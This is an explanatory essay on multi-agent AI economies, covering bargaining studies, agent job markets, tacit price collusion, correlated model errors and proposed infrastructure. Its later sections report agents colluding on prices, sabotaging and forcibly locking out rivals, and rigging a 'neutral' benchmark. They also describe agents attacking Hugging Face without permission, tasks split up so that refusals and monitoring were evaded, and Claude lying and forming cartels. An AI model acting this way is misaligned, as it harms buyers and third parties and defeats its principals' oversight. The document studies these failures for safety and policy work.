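Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent knew the budget. The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones.

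When both sides used the strong model, buyers obtained an average discount of 6.1%. Compared with that baseline, weak sellers facing a strong buyer received 9.5% less money, and weak buyers facing a strong seller paid about 2% more. The weak sellers' costs did not change, so their profit fell by more than 9.5%. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so property sales largely determined these percentages, which may not hold for cheaper goods such as telephones.

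Some agents also exceeded the buyer's budget, at a rate of 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.2% for GPT-4.1. Several models revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. Even without this mistake, agents with larger budgets bargained less hard, so giving an agent a high spending limit could cost its user money.

A better model can also increase the total gain from a trade. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, more capable models realised more of the available value and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. A household and a plumber may therefore both benefit if both have good agents. But a capable agent cannot create competition, and every buyer's agent in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) did worse when the seller had a monopoly.

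### Competing for work

Agents can also sell their labour. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) studies this with AI-Work, a simulation resembling a freelancing website. Its agents compete for separate jobs and keep what they earn, unlike the bidders in Economy of Minds, which all work on one task.

In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains in one skill. Each training session closes a tenth of the gap between the agent's current skill and perfect skill, so the first sessions help most. Nobody can observe an agent's skill directly. Clients see only its reputation, which depends on how well it did similar work before.

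The platform scores each bid with a formula. If *q* is the agent's reputation from 0 to 1 and *x* is its price as a fraction of the client's budget, the score in the standard version is:

q^0.6 / x^0.4

An agent with a reputation of 0.8 that asks for 90% of the budget scores 0.91. One with a reputation of 0.6 that asks for 55% scores 0.93 and would usually win, although the platform adds some random variation. A low price can therefore make up for a weaker reputation.

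Chiu and colleagues had eight language models compete for 100 rounds against two agents that each followed a simple fixed rule. Each round had 16 jobs, and an agent could take at most three. The table shows some of the results.

| Agent | Share of the market | Average winning price, as share of budget | Rounds spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 55% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 74% | 1.9% |
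| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 73% | 13.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 86% | 0% |
| Rule: specialise and bid 90% of budget | 7.1% | 91% | 20.8% |
| Rule: pursue the largest budgets | 5.2% | 80% | 11.1% |

The two most successful models hardly trained. GPT-OSS-120B won mostly by underbidding, which was sensible because a flat fee pays the same for good and bad work.

#### Which abilities win?

Chiu and colleagues used the agents' written reasoning to identify three habits that went with higher earnings: judging their own competitiveness, working out what their rivals were doing, and planning over many rounds. An agent with the first habit might notice that it keeps losing at a price its reputation should justify, and conclude that it is weaker than its reputation suggests.

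To test whether these habits caused the success, the researchers prompted agents to reason in all three ways. In markets where every language-model agent ran on GPT-5, agents with this prompt averaged a market share of 14.3%, compared with 9.7% and 9.3% for agents with two standard prompts. Each part of the prompt helped when tested separately, and judging one's own competitiveness helped most. Agents with the full prompt also trained more during recessions, when they had little income to lose.

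These gains came at other agents' expense, since market shares add up to 100%. The experiment shows which agents win, but it doesn't show whether clients would be better off if every agent used the prompt.

#### Wages and concentration

Agents were paid less when they could see the previous round's winning prices, because they undercut them. Across many variations of the rules, the average winning price near the end of the simulation was 61% of the client's budget when agents saw these prices and 71% when they didn't. In the main comparison, agents that saw prices also trained less. Paying agents for quality instead of a flat fee roughly doubled the average benefit to clients, from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale.

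The simulation leaves out the cost of compute, so agents profit at any price above zero. Real agents could not keep bidding below the cost of their compute, so pay may fall further in the simulation than it would in a real market. But if compute is much cheaper than human wages, real agents could still bid far below what the people competing with them earn.

An agent can also do many jobs at once, so the one with the best reputation could take them all. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was 0.70 with one type of job and fell to 0.24 with 64 types, where agents had a separate reputation for each type. But these figures come from 100 agents that acted at random, not from language models, so they show how the rules spread work around. In the market of language models, the limit of three jobs per agent would have prevented a monopoly anyway.

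### A pricing game

So far, competition has pushed prices down. A simple game shows when sellers can avoid this. Three sellers each pay 10 per unit for the same product. Buyers want 100 units in every round, will pay up to 20 per unit and always choose the cheapest seller. Sellers tied for the lowest price split the sales equally.

| Prices | Profit of one seller this round | Profit in later rounds |
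|---|---|---|
| All charge 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All charge 20 | 333 | 333 each round |
| One charges 19.99, the others 20 | 999 for the one that undercuts | 0 if the others then charge 10 |

If the sellers expect to meet only once, competition brings the price down to about 10, because each can gain by undercutting any higher price. If they expect to meet repeatedly, they can sustain a higher price. A seller that undercuts it earns almost 1,000 now, but loses its 333 in every later round if the others respond by charging 10 for ever. This threat is believable because once everyone charges 10, no seller can gain by changing its price alone.

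Let δ (delta) be the weight a seller puts on the next round, so that a profit of 100 in that round is worth 100δ today. If all three keep charging 20, each expects:

333⅓ × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 333⅓ / (1 − δ)

Undercutting is worth about 1,000, so the high price lasts if the value of cooperation, 333⅓ / (1 − δ), is at least 1,000. This requires a weight δ of at least 2/3. With a weight of 0.9, cooperation is worth 3,333 and sellers have no reason to undercut. With a weight of 0.5, it is worth only 667, and every seller would rather undercut.

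For *n* sellers, each receives 1/*n* of the total profit, and the same steps give:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two sellers need a weight δ of at least 0.5 to collude, and eight need 0.875. More sellers make collusion harder because each gains more by undercutting the others. But agents can change their prices every day or even every minute, and an interest rate of 5% a year reduces the value of tomorrow's profit by only about 0.01%. If nothing else reduced δ, then by the formula even 1,000 sellers could collude.

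Collusion faces other obstacles in real markets. A new firm may enter, or costs may differ too much for sellers to settle on one price. Rivals must also notice when a seller undercuts them. If they take *k* rounds to notice, that seller has the whole market for those rounds, and the condition for collusion becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. With three sellers and δ = 0.9, collusion survives a delay of three rounds but not four.

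The formula gives the conditions under which a high price can last, but it doesn't show whether sellers will reach that price, because charging 10 in every round is also stable. Human sellers often need to talk to agree on a price, so the important question about agents is whether they can do so without talking.

### Do agents collude?

Hadfield and Koh write that independent AI agents in repeated pricing games can collude tacitly, keeping prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. They call this finding remarkable and cite laboratory work by Calvano and colleagues (2020) and, on language models, by Fish and colleagues (2024), as well as evidence from real markets by Assad and colleagues (2024).

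The agents may not be using the threats in the pricing game. Some of the studies that Hadfield and Koh discuss suggest that algorithms that learn prices by trial and error collude because they explore too little. An algorithm may try a low price a few times, get a poor result and never return to it, so prices stay high even though undercutting would later have been profitable. More experimentation could solve this problem, but it would not stop collusion between sellers that understand the threat and respond to it.

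In August 2026 Anthropic reported a pricing game much like the one above, with three to eight agents that paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round three they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Nobody had to teach them the argument for collusion, which was surely in their training data.

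Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see one another's prices on a public board, and they matched prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone don't show it, since competing sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price. To judge whether the agents colluded, we need to know how far above cost their prices were.

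In AI-Work, by contrast, seeing past prices led agents to undercut one another. Several differences could explain this. AI-Work had more bidders, and its main comparison included eight models, which might respond differently to the same situation. Agents also saw only the winning prices, not every rival's bid, so it was harder to tell who had undercut the others. A low price could also win work that built an agent's reputation. Visible prices alone therefore don't determine whether agents collude or compete.

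Agents built on the same model may collude more easily, because each can expect the others to reason as it does. In the bargaining tests of *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, most models closed more deals with opponents from their own series. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that a developer could sell agents to competing firms and that the agents would succeed because they keep prices high together. But similarity can also break cooperation. In another of Anthropic's games, agents settled on the same strategy and then all betrayed one another at once. Cowen expects collusion among agents to be unstable, with some prices rising for a while and then dropping suddenly when the collusion breaks down or a new seller enters.

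### Why intent is hard to prove

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on prices, but allows them to look at one another's public prices and charge the same. The private messages in Anthropic's game would be strong evidence of an agreement. If the agents had only the public board, an investigator would find just a list of prices and a lawful instruction to maximise profit. As Cowen notes, the merchants may not have intended or understood what their agents were doing.

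The prices are also ambiguous evidence of collusion. When one seller cuts its price and another follows, the second may be punishing the first for undercutting a collusive price, or it may just be competing. An investigator would need to know the sellers' costs and track later prices. If the price soon climbs back well above cost, with no change in cost or demand, collusion becomes more likely.

An investigator can test a copy of an AI agent repeatedly under identical conditions, which is impossible with a human manager. The investigator could place the copy in a simulated market, have a rival undercut it and observe whether it retaliates and then returns to the high price. This would show how the agent behaves but not what its owner intended, and the result might differ with another prompt or a newer model. A rule that held firms responsible for their agents' pricing regardless of intent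 would avoid the need to establish what the owner wanted, but it would require a workable way to decide which prices are too high.

Other remedies would make collusion harder without requiring proof. Banning private messages between sellers' agents is an obvious first step, but Anthropic's second game suggests it may not be enough. Another remedy, drawn from the pricing game, is to limit how often sellers can change their prices. A seller who undercuts the others would then profit for longer before they could respond, but prices would also take longer to drop when costs fell.

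A marketplace could also show each price to buyers' agents but not to rival sellers. This would be hard to enforce, because a seller could send an agent posing as a customer. It might also raise prices. In AI-Work, hiding the winning prices raised what clients paid, because agents no longer knew which price to beat.

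## How can capable agents produce bad results together?

An agent that keeps its seller's prices high is doing its job well, but when several agents do this at once, buyers lose. Besides such collusion, Hammond and colleagues name two ways groups of competent agents can fail the people they work for: miscoordination, when the agents share a goal, and conflict, when their goals differ.

Conflict in this sense covers every outcome in which one party could have done better without leaving another worse off, whether or not the parties were hostile. The two stubborn agents that missed a £300 gain on a kitchen floor were therefore in conflict.

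Agents that are each good at a task can still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed twice.

These labels describe what the agents are trying to achieve. Hammond and colleagues treat similarity among agents as a separate risk, because it can make several kinds of failure worse. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so most agents may end up running on a small number of models, and a weakness in one model would appear in every agent built on it.

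### When every agent makes the same mistake

Suppose an insurer asks three agents whether a claim is valid and accepts the majority's answer. Each agent is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only when two or all three agents happen to err on the same claim:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The insurer then gets 2.8% of claims wrong. If the three agents are identical and always give the same answer, the vote changes nothing and the insurer gets 10% wrong.

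Most real groups fall in between. As a simple illustration, the table shows how often the majority would be wrong if all the agents reasoned identically on some share of claims and erred independently on the rest.

| Share of claims on which agents reason identically | Three agents | Eleven agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 8.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

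Suppose a group of agents decides by majority vote whether claims are true, and each agent alone is wrong about one claim in ten. Eleven agents would get about one claim in 3,400 wrong if their errors were independent. If they reasoned identically on half the claims, voting could not correct their errors on that half, and they would get about one claim in 20 wrong. Three agents with the same overlap would do almost as well, getting about one in 16 wrong.

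*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this effect in simulated markets where agents bet on the answers to questions. The errors of agents based on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If ρ is this correlation, a standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters that would be as useful as *N* agents:

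N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The result is about 1.4 for ten agents and never exceeds 1/ρ, about 1.5, however many agents join. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, a difference within the margin of error.

Agents can also make the same choice when the task doesn't require it. Besides the identical branch names and story titles, Anthropic reports an experiment in which each agent had to create something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by calculating the paths of light, or a compiler that can translate its own source code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

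### An overloaded queue

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

An agent that sends 30 requests a second may get ahead of agents that send one a minute. If they all do it, none gains an advantage and the requests overwhelm the system. This is a conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, because every agent could have done better if all had sent fewer requests. They give a more familiar example, in which an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. One assistant doing this is a minor nuisance, but if every diner had one, restaurants would appear fully booked when they were half empty.

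The experiment doesn't show how much of the overload came from the agents' similarity. Agents based on different models would have had the same reason to keep asking. Similarity may still have made the overload worse, because a mixed population would be more likely to include some agents that waited.

Anthropic suggests that agents could use a central forum to agree on how often to make requests. Whether they kept to the agreement would depend on their instructions and on their model's tendency to cooperate. Charging for each request, as Miller and Drexler proposed for processor time, would rely less on that tendency.

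### Trusting too much and too little

Agents also have to decide which reports to believe. Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scripted programs that acted as scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent was not told that any scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies would eventually contradict the other scouts' reports.

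With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, the agent chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the scout lied often. With the Sonnet models, accuracy fell to 62% as the scout lied more often. Newer models generally scored closer to an ideal agent that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it.

More suspicion would help here, but it could do harm when only one agent knows something important. Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to study this problem in people. In these tasks, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling facts that individual members hold.

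*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives the example of four agents choosing where to go in an emergency. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the water level in the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the group should take the road to North Hill.

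Anthropic ran 400 episodes of this kind of task for each model, using groups of four agents that discussed two options and then voted. Groups based on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups based on the other models between 17% and 36%. Choosing at random would have been right half the time, so in most groups discussion did not overcome the misleading facts the agents shared. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

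Li and colleagues found a similar gap with 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Across 65 tasks, groups were right 30.1% of the time, and single agents with all the facts 80.7%. They also gave three of the tasks to people, with these results:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

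Human groups share this weakness. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a study of such groups, explains that people mention shared facts more often than private ones and tend to offer facts that support the option they already prefer. The agents in Li and colleagues' tests could use a private fact once someone disclosed it, but they rarely considered that others might know things they hadn't mentioned. Larger groups did worse. A simple procedure for structuring the discussion improved results considerably.

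The two studies differ on whether better models solve the problem. Anthropic reports that more intelligent models perform better, while Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its skill at reasoning alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. Li and colleagues tested older models, and Anthropic's result depends heavily on Mythos 5, the only model in its test that did well.

Anthropic points out that no single level of trust would suit both experiments. An agent that readily dismisses sources that disagree with the rest will catch more liars, but it will also dismiss the one colleague who knows about the dam.

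### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In the hidden-profile tasks, all the agents were working towards the right answer. Anthropic also tested what happens when agents' instructions conflict, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Three agents based on the same model had to rewrite one program on a shared computer, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

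With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work while protecting their own. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out by force, some when all but one refused to take part any longer, and some when all the agents accepted a truce.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or remained unsettled. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to thoughtfulness, since the older models kept failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. In many of the peaceful runs, agents recognised that the others had different instructions, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to intervene.

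The agents' principals would not always want a truce. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which version of the program ran fastest. The agent working in the language Rust looked for a test that would appear neutral but favour its own version. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. If three different people had sent them, two of those people would have been overruled without knowing that a decision was being made. Asking a person takes longer but leaves the choice with someone entitled to make it.

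### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

Either driving model could have passed a test of its own country's rules, and each of the three programming agents might have finished its job alone. A single test can also miss damage that builds up gradually. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then answer factual questions about them. Its accuracy fell from about 96% with the original articles to under 60% after eight rewrites. The average loss was about four and a half percentage points per rewrite, which might seem tolerable to someone who tested only one.

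In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately in a security test coordinated without permission and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Some of them reasoned that they should continue because their peers were already taking part. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation) argues from this and similar cases that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each member is safe on its own. Testing one agent alone can show whether it would start an attack, but not whether it would join others in one. The evidence is limited because the test used models less inclined to refuse such tasks, and OpenAI had turned off its monitoring.

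Harmful work can also be divided among agents so that none has a reason to refuse. Anderson describes a spying campaign, disclosed in 2025, in which hackers had Claude split their work into harmless-looking tasks for other copies of Claude. Splitting the work this way evaded both the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. As of August 2026, he had found hardly any tests of groups of agents in the safety reports that developers publish with new models.

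### Would a more varied population be safer?

Most of these experiments used copies of one model in nearly identical situations. Agents in ordinary use will probably vary more, as Anthropic expects, and variety can help. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) examined systems of two programs that fail only if both programs fail. On one task, pairing a program written by a person with one written by AI made the system over 6,000 times more reliable, about twice the improvement from pairing two AI programs. The human and AI programs tended to fail on different inputs, which the study describes as rare.

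Using models from different companies may add less variety than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Competition to build better models may therefore make their remaining mistakes more alike.

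The same study simulated firms that use AI to screen job applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so shared errors may explain only part of the difference. But when one model wrongly ranks an applicant low, other models may make the same mistake.

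Forecasting errors also suggest that models are similar, though less strongly than the raw correlations imply. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events. But when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so part of the correlation comes from the events and would appear even if the models had nothing in common.

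*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied variety within panels of agents that assessed computer code, job applicants or scientific papers over five rounds, with feedback from the group between rounds. In most settings, disagreement among the agents fell by about half or more. Some of this could be healthy, since agents that correct one another's mistakes will also disagree less. Such correction doesn't easily explain the hiring experiment, in which the researchers instructed one agent to favour ethnic and gender stereotypes for two rounds. The other agents' ratings became biased too, and stayed biased after the researchers withdrew the instruction.

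When Ganesh and colleagues built panels from several different models, the bias still spread. In the code experiment, the panels reduced security flaws overall by up to half, but certain kinds of flaw became more common in the programs they approved. Mixing the models did not prevent this either. All the experiments used groups that repeatedly shared their assessments, so the results may not apply to agents that work separately. The results suggest that a mixed panel should record each agent's judgement before its members see one another's.

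An organisation that wants independent opinions therefore has to check how often its agents fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families can overstate how varied a group is, and recommends measuring the models' behaviour.

Variety also has a drawback. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found that mixed teams had more communication failures than teams based on one model, although they had less trouble recovering from mistakes. In the driving experiment, an extreme case, the two models failed because their training had made them different. An insurer that wants a second opinion on a claim should prefer different models, but cars on the same road need to follow a common rule.

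### Will better models solve the problem?

The newest models in Anthropic's tests were better at spotting the lying scout, and Mythos 5 was far better at finding the hidden answer and settling the dispute over the program. Hammond and colleagues had expected some of this in 2025, because they thought miscoordination would probably decline as agents became better at communicating and reasoning about one another. They were less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because an agent that is better at pursuing its objective may do more harm when that objective clashes with other people's interests.

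The dispute over the program supports both views. Mythos 5 agents nearly always reached a truce, but in some runs one agent first locked out the others and later reversed this. Mythos Preview agents sometimes did the same. Anthropic concludes that the more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner. Such action might be reversible on a test computer but not in a hospital or a bank.

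Training against one kind of failure can encourage another. Anderson writes that Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated vending business after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. Anthropic blamed the combination of this training and other business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which was trained without either. Training agents to cooperate has risks too. OpenAI believes that training its agents to work under an orchestrator made them more willing to defer to other agents, and that this contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

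Mythos 5's record of truces also comes from disputes between copies of the same model over instructions that someone had apparently mixed up. None of the agents had a principal who would profit from refusing to settle, as many principals in a market would. Those principals could choose an agent because it is stubborn.

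## What rules and shared systems could such a society run on?

If a principal can profit from a stubborn or dishonest agent, a market cannot depend on all its agents behaving well. Human markets have the same problem and deal with it through company registers, banks, receipts and courts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, 2025) proposes an equivalent for agents, using technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents themselves. It would link actions to the agents and people responsible, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. Chan expects it to become as indispensable to agents as HTTPS, the protocol for secure connections to websites, is to the internet.

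### How separate should an agent economy be?

In computing, a sandbox is a closed space where a program can run without damaging anything outside. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. Such an economy can be built deliberately, for example as a supervised trial, or arise unplanned as more people and firms start using agents.

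An agent economy can also be more or less permeable, depending on how far events in it can affect the human economy, and the reverse. Anthropic deliberately created an impermeable one when it reran its office market without exchanging any goods. Muse, which pays real shops with its users' money, belongs to a permeable one that is growing by default. Unless something changes, Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge in the same way. They concede that this would amount to agents taking part in the ordinary economy.

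The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows why permeability matters. US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. US regulators traced the start to one very large sale by an automated program. Other trading programs reacted to the fall, and to one another, faster than people could step in. Investors who sold near the bottom could lose real money, whereas the same crash in a closed simulation with play money would have harmed nobody.

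Agents that negotiate with one another could act faster than people can intervene. If two agents trade ten times a second, they will make 6,000 trades in the ten minutes a person might need to notice a problem and stop them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want safeguards in place beforehand. They expect the degree of separation between the agent economy and the human one to vary by sector, and say agents for high-risk work might first have to pass tests in a sealed sandbox.

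No single company can decide how permeable the economy will be. Amazon turned Muse away, but Muse's users could still buy from shops that use Shopify. A shop that refuses agents loses their business but only slightly reduces the risk of a crash, which everyone shares, so refusing makes little sense unless other shops do the same. A government could require separation within its borders, but agents can trade across them.

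### A currency for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes giving agents their own currency. A household's agent might hold 100 credits, spend them with other agents at any speed, and convert them to pounds only through an exchange that people supervise. If credits lost all their value in a few seconds, the household would lose what its 100 credits were worth, but its bank account would be safe.

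This assumes that people keep only small sums in credits. A firm that held a year's income in them could go bankrupt in a crash, even if the exchange were carefully supervised. Tomašev and colleagues note that separation depends partly on the sandbox's share of all economic activity. They also accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless, since agents have to buy things that people want. The exchange that makes the currency worth having could therefore also spread a crisis.

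The proposal also assumes that agents will use the credits. If a plumber's agent accepts pounds directly, a household has little reason to convert its money first. Requiring agents to use credits would restore the separation, but someone would need the power to enforce that rule.

Tomašev and colleagues also consider several smaller currencies, each tied to a town, a shared interest or a pool of compute. A failure in one would then be less likely to spread. They draw on existing community currencies. Early studies suggest that these strengthen social ties, but they have struggled to attract users. A currency that people can't exchange for others keeps its benefits local but is less useful for buying things from elsewhere.

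### Auctions with equal budgets

Separate credits would also make it possible to give every user the same budget, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as compute, data or priority in a queue. Tomašev and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used an imaginary auction to define a fair division of resources.

The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if it passes the envy test, meaning that nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover credits to their own. Equal budgets make this likely when everyone pays the same prices, because if Anna preferred what Ben had bought, she could have bought it herself.

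But prices may differ when agents bargain in pairs. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two agents that want the same holiday accommodation, where one gives way in return for credits. Suppose Anna values a beach flat at 60 credits and a city flat at 20, while Ben values them at 50 and 35. Both start with 100 credits. Ben's agent reaches the beach flat first but lets Anna have it for a payment. The table shows how much Anna and Ben each value their own flat and credits after the deal, and how much they value the other's.

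| Payment | Anna's share, to Anna | Ben's share, to Anna | Ben's share, to Ben | Anna's share, to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 142 | 138 | 153 | 132 |
| 25 | 135 | 145 | 160 | 125 |

A payment of 18 passes the test because Anna and Ben each prefer their own share. At 25, Anna would rather have Ben's share, yet she would agree to pay anything below 40 because she would still be better off than with the city flat and no payment. If Ben's agent bargains better, it can therefore push the price above 20, the highest that passes the test, even though both started with equal budgets. Tomašev and colleagues admit that capable agents may also bid more skilfully and make better use of what they win.

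The auction also has to give each person exactly one budget. Otherwise, someone who opened ten accounts would have 1,000 credits. Tomašev and colleagues suggest proof of personhood, a check that each account belongs to a different human being. BrightID does this by looking at a person's connections to people it has already verified, and Worldcoin by scanning the iris. People with no agent, or who don't want one to bid for them, would need some other way to get a share. If people could buy extra credits, those with more money would soon have larger budgets.

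### Mission economies

With equal budgets, users decide what agents work on. In a mission economy, a public body would instead reward agents for progress towards a shared goal. The idea comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest it for problems such as climate change and pandemics. They recommend starting with small trials, such as having agents run a university's energy grid, manage a city's delivery vehicles or share out water in a farming district.

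For this to work, people must agree on the goal, measure progress towards it and pay the agents that contributed. Paying them is hard when one agent uses the work of a second, which relied on a third. Economy of Minds solved a small version of this problem by having each agent pay the one before it, but its tasks had clear answers and its agents worked for the same experimenters.

Measurement is harder still, because agents can earn the reward without advancing the goal, as some of DeepMind's mathematical agents did. A farming district could check its reservoir, but it would be much harder to tell whether agents had reduced poverty or just improved the figures used to measure it.

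Missions also face political objections. Tomašev and colleagues cite a critique by Kirchherr and colleagues, who argue that missions oversimplify problems, rely too much on top-down direction, consult too narrow a range of people, favour chosen technologies and have unintended effects. For example, a mission to protect the environment might slow growth in poorer countries. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that missions have yet to produce results in many of the areas proposed for them. Agents might make the work easier to coordinate, but there would still be the question of who chooses the goal.

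### One purchase between two companies

Each of these proposals needs a way to tell agents apart, move money and settle disputes. So does an ordinary purchase, such as a café chain's agent ordering coffee from a roaster's agent.

Agents that work together must first be able to exchange messages. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google, lets agents from different developers communicate, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. But agents can exchange a message correctly and still misunderstand it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an order for coffee with the quantity "18" and the date "03-07-2026". The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Companies whose agents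 use the same form must therefore also agree on what its fields mean.

#### Identity and authority

The roaster's agent needs to know who is placing the order. A decentralised identifier can help. The café's agent signs its messages with a secret key, and the identifier leads to a public key that anyone can use to check the signature. This shows that the same key signed every message, but not which company owns that key. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a central directory that links every agent to the verified legal identity of its owner. The directory would also cover agents that other agents create.

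Next, the café's agent has to prove that it may place the order. It could show a verifiable credential, a digitally signed statement much like a licence. The café's finance department might issue one that permits coffee orders of up to £500 each until 31 December. The roaster's agent can check the signature without contacting the café. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in 2025, similarly uses signed records of what the buyer has authorised.

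However, the credential shows the seller how much the buyer can spend. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, some buyers' agents overpaid after revealing this. A zero-knowledge proof avoids the problem by using cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. The café's agent could prove that it can pay £300 without disclosing its £500 limit. The café's bank should also enforce the limit, in case someone tricks the agent into ignoring it.

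#### Payment and records

The café may not want to pay until the coffee arrives. A smart contract, a program that carries out the terms of an agreement automatically, could hold the money and release it when the courier confirms delivery. But the contract can't assess whether the coffee is good. For such judgements, *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests an AI judge, which would need protection from agents that try to manipulate it. For riskier work, the seller's agent could also deposit a bond, which it would lose if it acted maliciously or negligently.

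Both companies then need a record they can trust. In an append-only ledger, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. If the roaster later changed "bags" to "crates", that entry's code would no longer match the one stored in the next entry, which would reveal the change.

#### Reputation and disputes

If the coffee arrives on time, the café can give the roaster's agent a signed statement saying so. Over many sales, these statements form a track record that the agent can show to new customers. But a dishonest seller can abandon a bad record and return under a new identity, unless all its identities can be traced to the same owner. It can also fill small orders honestly and then cheat on a large one, a strategy that Reid and colleagues call last-mile betrayal.

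If 18 crates arrive in July, the companies need someone to decide whose reading of the order was correct. Reid and colleagues suggest that the contract name an arbitrator, specify what counts as evidence and allow time to cancel large orders. An agent can commit its company to a deal in a second, but the company can't reverse it alone, and arbitration still takes place at human speed. Tomašev and colleagues propose in *Virtual Agent Economies* that automated systems place temporary holds on disputed transactions and send the hardest cases to people.

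Many of the parts exist, but not yet as one working system for agents.

| Need | Already available | Still proposed or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | A2A and MCP | Shared meanings for the terms agents use |
| Identity | Decentralised identifiers | A directory that ties every agent to a legal owner |
| Authority and limits | Signed credentials; AP2 for payments | General acceptance between companies that share no platform |
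| Payment | Ordinary checkouts, as with Muse and Shopify | Payment that depends on an AI judge |
| Records | Each company's own logs | A shared record that shows any tampering |
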